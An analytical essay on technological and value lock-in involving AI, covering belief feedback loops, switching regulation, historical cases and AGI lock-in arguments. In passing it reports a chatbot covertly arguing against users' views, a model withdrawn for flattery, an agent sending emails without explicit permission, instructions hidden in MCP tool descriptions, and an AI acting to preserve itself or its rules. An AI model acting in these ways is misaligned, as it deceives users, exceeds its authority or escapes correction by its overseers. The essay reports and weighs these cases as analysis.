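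Their mathematical model has N members, one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone gets some new but imperfect evidence in each round. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

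(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The group eventually finds the right answer if the result is 1 or less, but is certain not to if it is more than 1. Above 1, new evidence adds about the same amount of confidence each round while recycled confidence grows exponentially, so early mistakes soon outweigh anything the group learns later.

With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With a million users, the threshold falls to 0.001. These low thresholds depend on the AI counting every user's opinion as separate evidence. If the AI only averaged the opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the expression would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

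They next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, giving the copies initial opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their views. In a run of 200 rounds about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the copies' opinions started out divided and ended up close to one extreme. The same happened on the other three topics. But the copies never saw any new evidence, and their instructions told them how far to trust the authority. The simulation therefore shows how such a loop could work, but it is weak evidence about how people would behave in one.

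The usage data are more realistic but harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of WildChat messages from 167,062 people and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a new version of a model.

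When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after an update. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. Qiu and colleagues accept that they don't know why variety fell. A new version may attract different kinds of work, and the subjects people raise with a chatbot are a poor guide to what they believe.

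### Whether AI narrows what people think

People let AI speak for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study of 1,501 British adults, AI models wrote paragraphs expressing each participant's political opinions. Participants could edit the paragraphs to reflect their views, but they changed only 23 per cent of them, usually only slightly.

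If an AI's wording leans one way, many small changes could add up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a network in which 60 per cent of users communicated through AI. The average opinion on abortion moved towards the AI's slant, most of all when the public was almost evenly divided at the start. It also moved further when users were less stubborn, so the size of the effect depends on an assumption about how easily people change their minds.

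A field experiment suggests that chatbots don't easily change users' political views in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, some used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

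The secret version had few chances to persuade anyone, because only 60 per cent of its users ever had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But if the other 40 per cent were unaffected, the average effect on the 60 per cent was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. This is good evidence against quick and unnoticed persuasion on one policy. It is weaker evidence about values that influence nearly every answer, such as how cautious to be, or about people who grow up using chatbots.

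Models from different companies may also reinforce one another by giving similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested.

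Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to how the earlier study measured similarity. It treated a score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged, but 20 to 32 per cent of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, just because they answered the same question. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither study compared the models with people, who might also say that time is like a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so this kind of sameness is easy to avoid.

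The evidence on writing style is more consistent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who wrote with AI produced more similar texts, even when they used models from different companies. But people can write in the same style and still disagree.

### Whether AI keeps research on existing paths

Research is a good place to look for narrowing, because scientists leave a record of what they study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and tended to be in areas with plenty of data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, so each had a good reason to use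 it even if science as a whole became narrower.

Most of those papers used older kinds of machine learning, and the results for language models are preliminary. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, too few to have narrowed science much by themselves.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a change in the opposite direction. They used signs of AI writing in 2.1 million preprints to identify scientists who had started using language models. Those scientists became 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and slightly less famous. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this, since scientists who adopt it early may differ from the rest.

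The two findings can both be true. A language model may help a scientist find obscure work on her subject, while the need for large amounts of data limits which subjects she can study with AI. Neither finding measures whether there is a better approach that nobody has tried.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science is probably locked into theories that are not the best possible, because training, funding and publishing all reward small improvements to existing ones. The argument is plausible, but it rests on historical examples, and he has no way to measure how good the untried theories would be. For example, he thinks the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow may be so difficult partly because they are the wrong description. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI agents, to the prize problem about these equations, without changing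 the equations. The established approach may therefore have been less limiting than he thought. But if AI makes established theories more productive, scientists will also have less reason to look for new ones.

### How quickly developers revise values

Developers have often changed their written principles. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed advice on style, because it wants more capable models to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

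Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasons for its principles, and said it expected to revise this one too.

These revisions happened very quickly compared with changes to a railway gauge, but they changed the form of the documents more than the basic values. Honesty and avoiding harm appear in every version from both companies. That may be because they are good values, and it is hardly a reason to worry. Still, frequent rewriting doesn't prove that a company would make a fundamental change, and a new document has no effect on a model until the company trains it to follow the document.

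Users can also resist a change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter people too much. But some users were very attached to the model's warmth. When OpenAI removed the model in August, they complained that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and their protests made the company bring it back. OpenAI removed it again the following February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That could still have been several hundred thousand people, and many of them protested again.

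Resistance from its fans kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months. Fans of a chatbot gain little from one another's choices, unlike people who share a keyboard layout or a messaging app, so no network effect held the remaining fans in place as others left. OpenAI could also withdraw the model on its own because GPT-4o ran only on computers that the company controlled or licensed, whereas a company that lets people download a model's weights can't take them back.

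## Laws and standards meant to keep switching possible

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users who objected could download their conversations but not the model. Governments and standards bodies have been trying for decades to make it easier to switch suppliers, and how well this works depends on which cause of lock-in they address.

Portability lets customers take their data, phone number or settings to another supplier, which lowers switching costs. Interoperability lets products from different suppliers work together. This weakens network effects, because someone who leaves can still reach the people who stay. An open standard, such as UTF-8, is a published specification that anyone may use, so no one company controls an interface that everybody else needs.

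Suppose a woman thinks a rival messaging app is better than her own by 3 units. Moving her old messages would take 2 units of effort, and she would lose 10 units of value if she lost touch with her friends.

| Rule | Better app | Moving messages | Losing friends | Net gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |
| Portability | 3 | 0 | −10 | −7 |
| Interoperability | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
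| Both | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Portability alone would not persuade her to move. It works much better for telephones, because the networks already connect calls to one another.

### Keeping a phone number

American mobile customers who changed company had to give up their number until November 2003, when regulators made numbers portable. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* found that average prices then fell by $0.50 a month for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.30 for medium plans and $8 for large ones. Prices probably fell most on large plans because companies had been charging more to heavy callers, who would find it hardest to leave because they had more people to tell about a new number.

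Economic theory allows prices to rise or fall when switching gets easier, as Ferreira and Telang (2016) note in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*. If a company can overcharge a captive customer by $5 a month for two years, it can afford to spend up to $120 on a free handset to attract her. Portability removes the overcharge, but it also removes the company's reason to give away the handset.

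In an international comparison, number portability lowered prices where customers could move their number in less than five days, but had no visible effect where it took longer. Portability also meant that callers could no longer tell from a number which network it belonged to, and so what the call would cost. Buehler and Haucap (2003), in *Mobile Number Portability*, showed that losing this information could let networks charge more for incoming calls, which made the overall benefit uncertain.

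### Microsoft's servers and Britain's banks

In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to tell rivals how Windows computers communicated with office servers, which store shared files and check passwords. Rival servers could not do these jobs as smoothly without that information, so companies that used Windows computers had a good reason to buy Microsoft's servers too.

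Microsoft first asked for 2.98 per cent of a rival's product revenue in return for the information. It settled on a flat fee of €10,000 in October 2007, after losing in court, and the Commission fined it twice more for the delay. The flat fee mattered most to Samba's developers, whose program lets other systems work with Windows networks. Anyone can copy Samba for free, so they couldn't pay a royalty on each sale. They got the documents in December 2007 and released a full substitute for Microsoft's password and directory server in December 2012, almost nine years after the order.

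The order clearly made a rival product possible, but its effect on Microsoft's market share is unknown. By 2012 many companies were starting to rent servers from cloud providers instead, so the remedy arrived after its intended market had begun to shrink.

UK open banking began with a 2017 order from the competition regulator that required the country's nine largest banking groups to let customers share their account data with other companies and make payments through those companies. A customer approves access at her bank, so she doesn't have to give a budgeting app her password. The service started on 13 January 2018, and TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* reports that 145 authorised companies offer services through it.

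Adoption was slow at first. About one in 17 consumers and businesses used open banking in 2021 and one in five by March 2025, according to UKTN's *One in five consumers and businesses use open banking, report finds* (2025). Open Banking Limited (2026), which runs the system, reported 16.56 million connected users and 32.93 million payments in November 2025. Those payments were under 1 per cent of the roughly 4 billion that people and businesses in Britain make each month.

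The number of people is also lower than 16.56 million. Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025* counts connections to each bank brand, so someone who connects accounts at two brands counts twice. However, the figures leave out banks that were not part of the original order.

Open banking has not led many people to change banks. The national switching service moved around a million current accounts a year before open banking began, and the number has not risen sharply since. But customers can now use another company's service without closing their account, so open banking has been more successful than the switching figures suggest.

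### Rights that few people can use

Since May 2018, Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, has given people the right to receive personal data they provided to a company in a format a computer can read. The right doesn't cover what the company inferred about them, and the company has to send the data directly to a rival only if this is technically feasible. When the researchers Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 requests under this right, they received files in many different formats, some of which did not meet the law's requirements.

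Few people seem to have used the right to change supplier. Even a perfect copy of a user's data is of little use if no other service can read it, or if the user's friends are still on the old service. Someone who downloads ten years of social media posts gets an archive, but nobody on another network will see those posts unless she starts again there.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for "gatekeepers", a few very large companies including Meta, Google and Apple. Meta has to let smaller messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask. The duty first covered messages between two people, then expanded to groups, and will include calls from September 2027.

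Efforts to make messaging apps work with one another have so far achieved very little. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, if they turned the feature on. Signal and Threema, two better-known rivals, had refused to connect because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy. Project Liberty's *Is AI working for you (or are you working for it)?* reported in 2026 that the arrangements still did not make the apps seamlessly compatible.

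Their refusal is a problem for the whole approach, because the law can make Meta open its network but can't make rivals join. A service that promotes itself as collecting less data has good reason to stay out, and most of its users probably have WhatsApp anyway.

### Changing cloud provider

Many cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage, have charged customers to move their data elsewhere. The EU's Data Act has restricted these charges since September 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that customers can start a switch with at most two months' notice. The old provider then has to help them complete it within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. Before 12 January 2027, the provider may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from that date it may not charge for the switch at all.

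According to *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), providers can still impose a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed contract early and charge for data transfers when a customer uses two clouds side by side.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, relaxing some of the switching rules for custom-built services and smaller providers under older contracts. The proposal kept the ban on switching charges, and in July 2026 *EU Data Act* (Langer, 2026) still gave January 2027 as the date the ban takes effect.

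Large cloud companies were already dropping their transfer fees when the Act took effect, according to Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* (2025). This may have been fairly easy for them, because the fees can be a small part of the cost of leaving. Suppose a company pays 5 cents per gigabyte to move out 500 terabytes, or $25,000 in total. If it also has to spend $1 million rewriting programs that use the old provider's special features, the fee is only about 2 per cent of the total cost.

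### What can move from one AI product to another

An AI model that manages someone's calendar needs a connection to the calendar program. If 10 AI products each needed a separate connection to each of 100 programs, developers would have to write 1,000 connections. With a common format, they would need to write only 110, one for each product and one for each program.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, is the most widely used format of this kind. A program that supports MCP gives the AI product a list of its tools, with a description of what each does and what information it needs. The model chooses a tool, the AI product sends the request, and the program returns the result. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* notes that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now manages MCP. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block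 set up the foundation in December 2025, so no single AI company controls the format.

MCP standardises the connection but does not give anyone the right to connect. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack data.

MCP also leaves most of what a user has built up around a model where it was.

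| What the user has built up | Can it move? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Yes, as text, but the new model may respond differently |
| Connections to other programs | Yes, if both AI products support MCP and the program's owner allows it |
| Chat history | Often as a download, but the new product may not be able to use it well |
| Memory | Sometimes, usually as a written summary |
| Fine-tuned behaviour | Not from a model whose weights the supplier keeps, but the customer can reuse its training examples |

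The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes a common format for chat histories and a free tool that turns a ChatGPT download into background information for other agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw. A new agent may still lack information the old one had. Users can transfer written notes, but if the old agent had only inferred a client's preferences from hundreds of conversations, the new one has to infer them again.

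In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion published an open letter, *Interoperable Context*, in favour of letting customers move instructions, skills and documents from one agent to another. But the companies also wrote that users and platforms may reasonably expect chat histories and memories, which are the hardest things for a customer to recreate, to stay private within one platform. Platforms should not share a customer's memories without her permission, but privacy is a poor reason to stop her from taking them with her. FitzGerald's *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* proposes a right to export memories, chat histories and uploaded files in standard formats that people can read, which would do much more to prevent lock-in than the letter's proposal.

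### Opening phones to rival assistants

A rival assistant also needs the same access to a phone as the built-in one. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android phones, where Google reserves many functions for its own assistant, Gemini. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to competitors free of charge, including answering to a spoken name, reading the screen and operating other apps (*Alphabet specification proceedings*). Google must make most of these changes by August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their names at the same time.

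Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) called the draft order "substantive and well-targeted". In September, Google asked an EU court to annul the final version, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order applies to Google's operating system, not to AI models. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* points out that AI models are not among the services the Digital Markets Act regulates.

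The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants much broader rules. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) lists 29 Google products connected to Gemini, including Gmail, Maps and Chrome, and argues that no newcomer can match those connections. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a June 2026 report in which Sally Hubbard recommends interoperability, audits, limits on surveillance, and a ban on using control of AI infrastructure to shut out rivals.

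Hubbard also wants AI agents that do the work of human agents to have fiduciary duties, which would require them to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must. For example, an agent booking a flight could not choose a more expensive ticket because the airline paid the agent's developer a commission. This duty would protect even users who never switch, whereas interoperability mostly helps those who are willing to. The duty would be hard to enforce because users seldom see the tickets their agents rejected. A draft American bill, the AI AGENT Act, combines the two approaches, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

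### The risks of forcing systems open

Google's main objection to the Android order is that it endangers users' privacy and security. An assistant that can read email and operate apps can do a lot of damage if it is dishonest or someone tricks it. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) mentions a researcher whose ChatGPT sent emails without explicit permission after being told only to "continue". Google can require certification for five of the 11 features, but not for the other six, which include live data from the microphone, camera and screen. Users can let an uncertified assistant use the restricted features, and Google warns that scammers will talk people into it.

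Google has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is real. Bologa suggests testing every assistant, including Google's own, with attacks such as a malicious calendar invitation. This seems right, because it would show whether Google's rivals are more dangerous than Gemini.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the final order for giving Google back, through certification, some control over which rivals get in. The Commission has tried to limit this control with independent certifiers and a four-week deadline for decisions. Stricter checks make users safer but also make it easier for Google to obstruct a competitor, so regulators can't fully satisfy both concerns.

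Rules can also favour large companies in simpler ways. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* notes that the Data Act's switching rules have no general exemption for small providers. A compliance cost of $200,000 a year would be a tenth of the revenue of a $2 million company, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. Easier switching does not always hurt established companies. Research on a large worldwide sample of mobile operators found that number portability made them more profitable.

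A mandate can also preserve a standard after something better appears. In 2009 phone makers agreed with the European Commission to use micro-USB chargers. Because the agreement was voluntary, they could later switch to USB-C, which was better. A law requiring micro-USB might have delayed that switch for years. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* makes a similar point about the Digital Markets Act, which legislators wrote without AI agents in mind.

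The Android order partly avoids this because it specifies what rivals must be able to do but leaves the technical design to Google. Google also has to share improvements to the 11 features as soon as its own services get them. That keeps the rules up to date, but Google has less reason to invent a feature if its competitors get it free on the same day. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), written about the April draft, warned that regulators would have no way to reduce access as assistants became more autonomous. Under the final order, Google can ask again for restrictions, which offers some protection but is slow.

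No law requires MCP, but it could become hard to replace because it has increasing returns to adoption, as in Arthur's model. Its weaknesses could therefore last too. For instance, MCP passes tool descriptions to the model as ordinary text, so a dishonest developer can hide instructions in them. If the best solution needed an incompatible format, many developers would probably filter out suspicious text instead, much as programmers used windowing to avoid storing four-digit years.

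But MCP is easier to replace than a railway gauge. A converter between two protocols is only software, and AI agents can now write much of it. An AI product can also support both protocols while developers move their programs across one at a time.

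## Whether AI is more prone to lock-in than earlier technologies

The table lists the main historical cases. Most of the durations are approximate, and several of the verdicts on inferiority are matters of judgement.

| Case | How long it lasted | What held it in place | Shown to be inferior? | What ended or eased it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | Over 150 years | Typists' training | No; any loss is probably 6 per cent or less | Nothing so far |
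| Standard railway gauge | About 200 years | New trains must fit old track | No, though engineers often wanted it wider | Nothing so far |
| Southern 5-foot gauge | About 50 years | Little gain from converting alone | Yes, because other regions used another gauge | A fixed date in 1886 |
| Small British coal wagons | About a century | Split ownership and the law | Probably | Nationalisation |
| VHS | About 25 years | Shared tapes and recorders | No | DVD |
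| Driving on the left in Sweden | 32 years after experts advised a change | Everyone had to move together, and voters objected | Probably | A fixed date in 1967 |
| US customary units | Over 50 years after the Metric Conversion Act | Habit and easy conversion | For some uses | Some industries switched |
| Imperial units in Australia | Over a century | Habit, tools and signs | Mainly because trading partners were going metric | A series of dates in the 1970s |
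| Japan's two grid frequencies | About 130 years | Generators and customers' equipment | Yes, two are worse than one | Converters eased it |
| American portage towns | Over a century after the portages closed | People want to be near other people | No | Nothing so far |
| Roman town sites in France | Over 1,500 years | Bishops, markets and residents | Probably, for some towns away from water | Canals eased it |
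| Roman town sites in Britain | About 400 years | The army's roads and existing towns | Some were, once trade moved to water | The collapse of town life |
| London's old streets | Over 350 years after the fire | Property rights | No | Nothing so far |
| Coal power in Britain | 142 years | Existing plants and mining interests | Yes, counting the damage to the climate | Gas, renewables, a carbon tax and lower demand |
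| The IRS master file | About 60 years | Complex rules and connected systems | Probably | A replacement is partly in use |
| Two-digit years | About 40 years | Existing programs and data | Yes | The year 2000 |
| ASCII | Almost 60 years | Existing files and programs | Yes, for most languages | UTF-8, which contains it |
| Zawgyi in Myanmar | About 10 years | People had to read each other's messages | Yes, especially for minority languages | A national switch with converters |

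Six of these 18 choices were clearly inferior by the end. People have abandoned three of them, and UTF-8 has absorbed ASCII. Myanmar was replacing Zawgyi when the reports on it appeared, and Japan still has both frequencies. Of the five choices that nobody has shown to be inferior, only VHS has disappeared. Clearly inferior choices therefore seem less likely to survive. But these are famous cases, not a random sample, and a better alternative both ends an old choice and makes it look inferior.

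### Routes of escape

A fixed date helps when nobody wants to switch first. It worked when the Southern railways changed gauge and when Sweden's drivers moved to the right side of the road, and the year 2000 was a fixed deadline for repairing software that stored years as two digits. AI suppliers already impose such dates on their customers when they withdraw old models.

A converter lets people leave an established system one at a time, but it may also remove their reason to leave. Compatibility with ASCII helped UTF-8 spread, while Japan's converter stations and France's canals made it easier to stay with the existing system.

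A cheaper technology can replace an established one without users agreeing to switch together. Britain's power companies, for example, moved from coal to gas and renewables one plant at a time. But somebody usually has to pay for the new technology while it is still expensive, as German electricity customers did for solar power.

The collapse of Roman rule eventually led to better town sites in Britain, but nobody would choose collapse as a way to escape lock-in. Smaller disasters often change little, as in London after the Great Fire.

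The British coal wagons went out of use by a different route. The state first took over both the railways and the mines, so the same owner would pay for the change and gain from it.

AI could also end QWERTY's dominance by making typing less necessary, without typists having to agree on a better layout. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) argues that offices depend on keyboards only because people had to enter text in a form computers could process, and that AI that understands speech removes that need. Hua's middle scenario puts the change between 2035 and 2045, with typing surviving in specialist work, but the full range runs from 2028 to 2060. One obstacle is that many people can't dictate in a shared office.

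### Five differences between AI and older technologies

AI chips last five or six years and suppliers often withdraw models sooner, while a coal plant can run for 40 years. But a standard can outlast the equipment built to it, as the railway gauge has, and Nvidia's CUDA software could too. A model's weights also never wear out, so anyone who keeps a copy and a suitable computer could still run the model in a century.

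Very few parties have to coordinate to change a leading AI model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on its own, whereas Sweden had to get 8 million people to switch to driving on the right. The same concentration lets a few companies make choices for everyone else. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls early choices about training data and rules "foundational imprints" because they may leave traces in later models. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to keep developing AI differently, which would make it harder for one set of choices to dominate worldwide.

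Retraining a model also takes much less work than retraining its users. If ten million typists each needed 100 hours to learn Dvorak, the switch would take a billion hours, whereas a company can retrain a model once and deploy it to every customer. But those customers may have adapted their own work to the AI they already use. Schieferdecker extends Hooker's hardware lottery idea to software engineering, arguing that companies will shape their methods and skills around whichever AI agent platforms are already common.

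Hila adapts Arthur's payoff to show how people could get stuck relying on AI:

payoff = quality of the result / effort + r × number of users

Suppose a report written without AI has a quality of 9 and takes 3 units of effort, for a payoff of 9/3 = 3. With AI, the quality is 8 and the effort is 1, so the payoff is 8. If people then stop checking and the quality falls to 4, the payoff is still 4, which is higher than it was without AI. They keep using AI even though their reports are less than half as good as before, and the gain from doing what everyone else does makes it even harder to stop. The formula probably exaggerates the danger, because dividing by effort ranks almost any effortless report above an excellent one, and few employers would agree with that ranking.

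AI is a better converter than any other technology in the table, but it can keep old systems going as well as help people leave them. Schön and colleagues quote an expert who worries that AI lets companies stay competitive for longer, and they point out that it mostly makes small improvements to existing industries, including polluting ones. Mabrok suggests that AI could become the most powerful cause of lock-in ever, because it makes established scientific theories harder to abandon. He doesn't measure this effect, and the same tools also make rival theories easier to test.

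Values are harder to convert than file formats. If two AI systems have to enforce the same law but interpret it differently, no adapter can reconcile their interpretations.

The last difference is that an established AI, unlike a keyboard, could act to preserve itself. People have defended old technologies, as coal companies did by lobbying and GPT-4o's fans did by protesting, but people grow old, lose interest or run out of money. An AI with the power to interpret and enforce a rule could defend that rule directly, and would not die or forget. Nobody has to build such a system, and a designer could instead build one that helps people revise their rules.

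Companies can currently switch their models off, so AI is in most respects easier to change than a railway gauge. The case for much longer lock-in depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### How AI could preserve values for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It does not claim that such lock-in will happen.

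They define a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome has gone from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. This is broader than the economists' definition, because it requires neither a switching cost nor a better alternative. Human extinction counts, and so would a society that never wanted to change. They avoid defining lock-in as something "almost impossible to change", because whether a change is possible depends on who might make it. For example, an AI might be able to alter a law but never do so because its makers designed it to dislike the idea.

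Their argument starts with how an institution could preserve its goals. Writing records only a little of what its author thought, so nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a new technology. An institution with AGI could have an artificial mind discuss the founders' aims with them at length, store that mind, and restart it whenever a hard case came up.

Digital error correction would protect that mind from accidental changes. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the result is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, it is wrong about 0.001 per cent of the time. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would store them far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

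It would also need AI systems that reliably pursued its goals, which researchers call alignment. Nobody knows how to guarantee this today. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough and small differences in values might not matter. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would give it time for slow and expensive checks.

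Even a well-aligned system has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might alter its values. The institution could limit this drift by regularly resetting its systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If it were very afraid of drift, it could also ban philosophy. Before an important decision, it could restart several copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and check whether they agreed.

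Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might turn against them, but AI could do those jobs. Finnveden and colleagues consider the cost of having an AI watch each person full time. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match one human brain cost about $10 an hour. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion, or about 6 per cent of output. They cite estimates that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They also doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

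The remaining threat is disruption from outside. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risk that a natural disaster ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed at that level, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution could have a better chance, since it could not catch a disease and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked out the sun. To last, it would also have to stop other people from building comparable weapons or leaving Earth to found a rival.

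Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing goals and surviving disruptions, and less sure about alignment and drift. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime might not need all this technology at the start. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

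Ten such stages would last about 10,000 years, and if the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Indefinite lock-in requires the risk to keep shrinking. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. MacAskill gives reasons to expect AI to reduce the risk, such as better forecasting and more loyal enforcement, but he can't show that it would fall fast enough.

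He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because powerful people might be able to change their society but never choose to. He uses the term for effects that could easily have been different, last for much of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. Besides AGI institutions, he thinks they could come from leaders who do not age, people who permanently fix their own values, or space settlements that are much easier to defend than to attack. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be.

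AI could also enforce a bad agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a treaty that could stay in force after both sides came to regret it. This would be worse than anything in the table, because the two sides could not end the treaty by agreeing to. People who all want to leave an ordinary standard can at least try to agree on a date to switch, as the Southern railways did.

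### Weak points in the argument

The historical cases can test only some of these premises. They offer evidence about rivals, how hard it is to coordinate a change, and whether an organisation's members remember why it made a rule. None of the cases involved an AI or an enforcer that never died, so they can't show whether an AI's goals would remain stable or how well such an enforcer would do its job. Every case in the table also lasted less than 2,000 years, which is 0.2 per cent of a million.

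Today's models are poor evidence that an AI's values would be permanent, since a few hundred training examples can shift them. But Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, ordinary politics would probably give way to control by misaligned AI. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people would get only one chance to set an AI's values. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he suggests there might be a long period in which people could watch how AI behaved and reward what they liked. Such a period would make an early mistake less likely to last, but a regime could also use it to make its own values permanent.

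Hanson's main objection is that lasting a long time is different from keeping the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change what they value. Software can last forever too, yet it "consistently rots". Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* explains that changes to a large program tend to tie together parts that used to be separate. Each later change is then harder to make, and the owners usually end up discarding the program and starting again.

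The IRS's master file partly supports him. It has become very hard to change, but that is also much of the reason it is still in use, so rot can prolong lock-in as well as end it. A rule can survive this way, however, after everyone has forgotten its purpose. Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires an institution that still understands its purpose and pursues it competently. Resetting its systems would prevent the rot that comes from accumulated changes, but after a thousand years a restarted mind would have a great deal to catch up on.

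Copies of the same AI would also share its weaknesses. Majority voting corrects random errors, but if one copy accepts a bad argument, the others probably will too. Presenting the evidence in different orders would catch some of these mistakes, but not those that every copy makes regardless of the order.

Leaders who never age might matter less than MacAskill suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power for some other reason first. However, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

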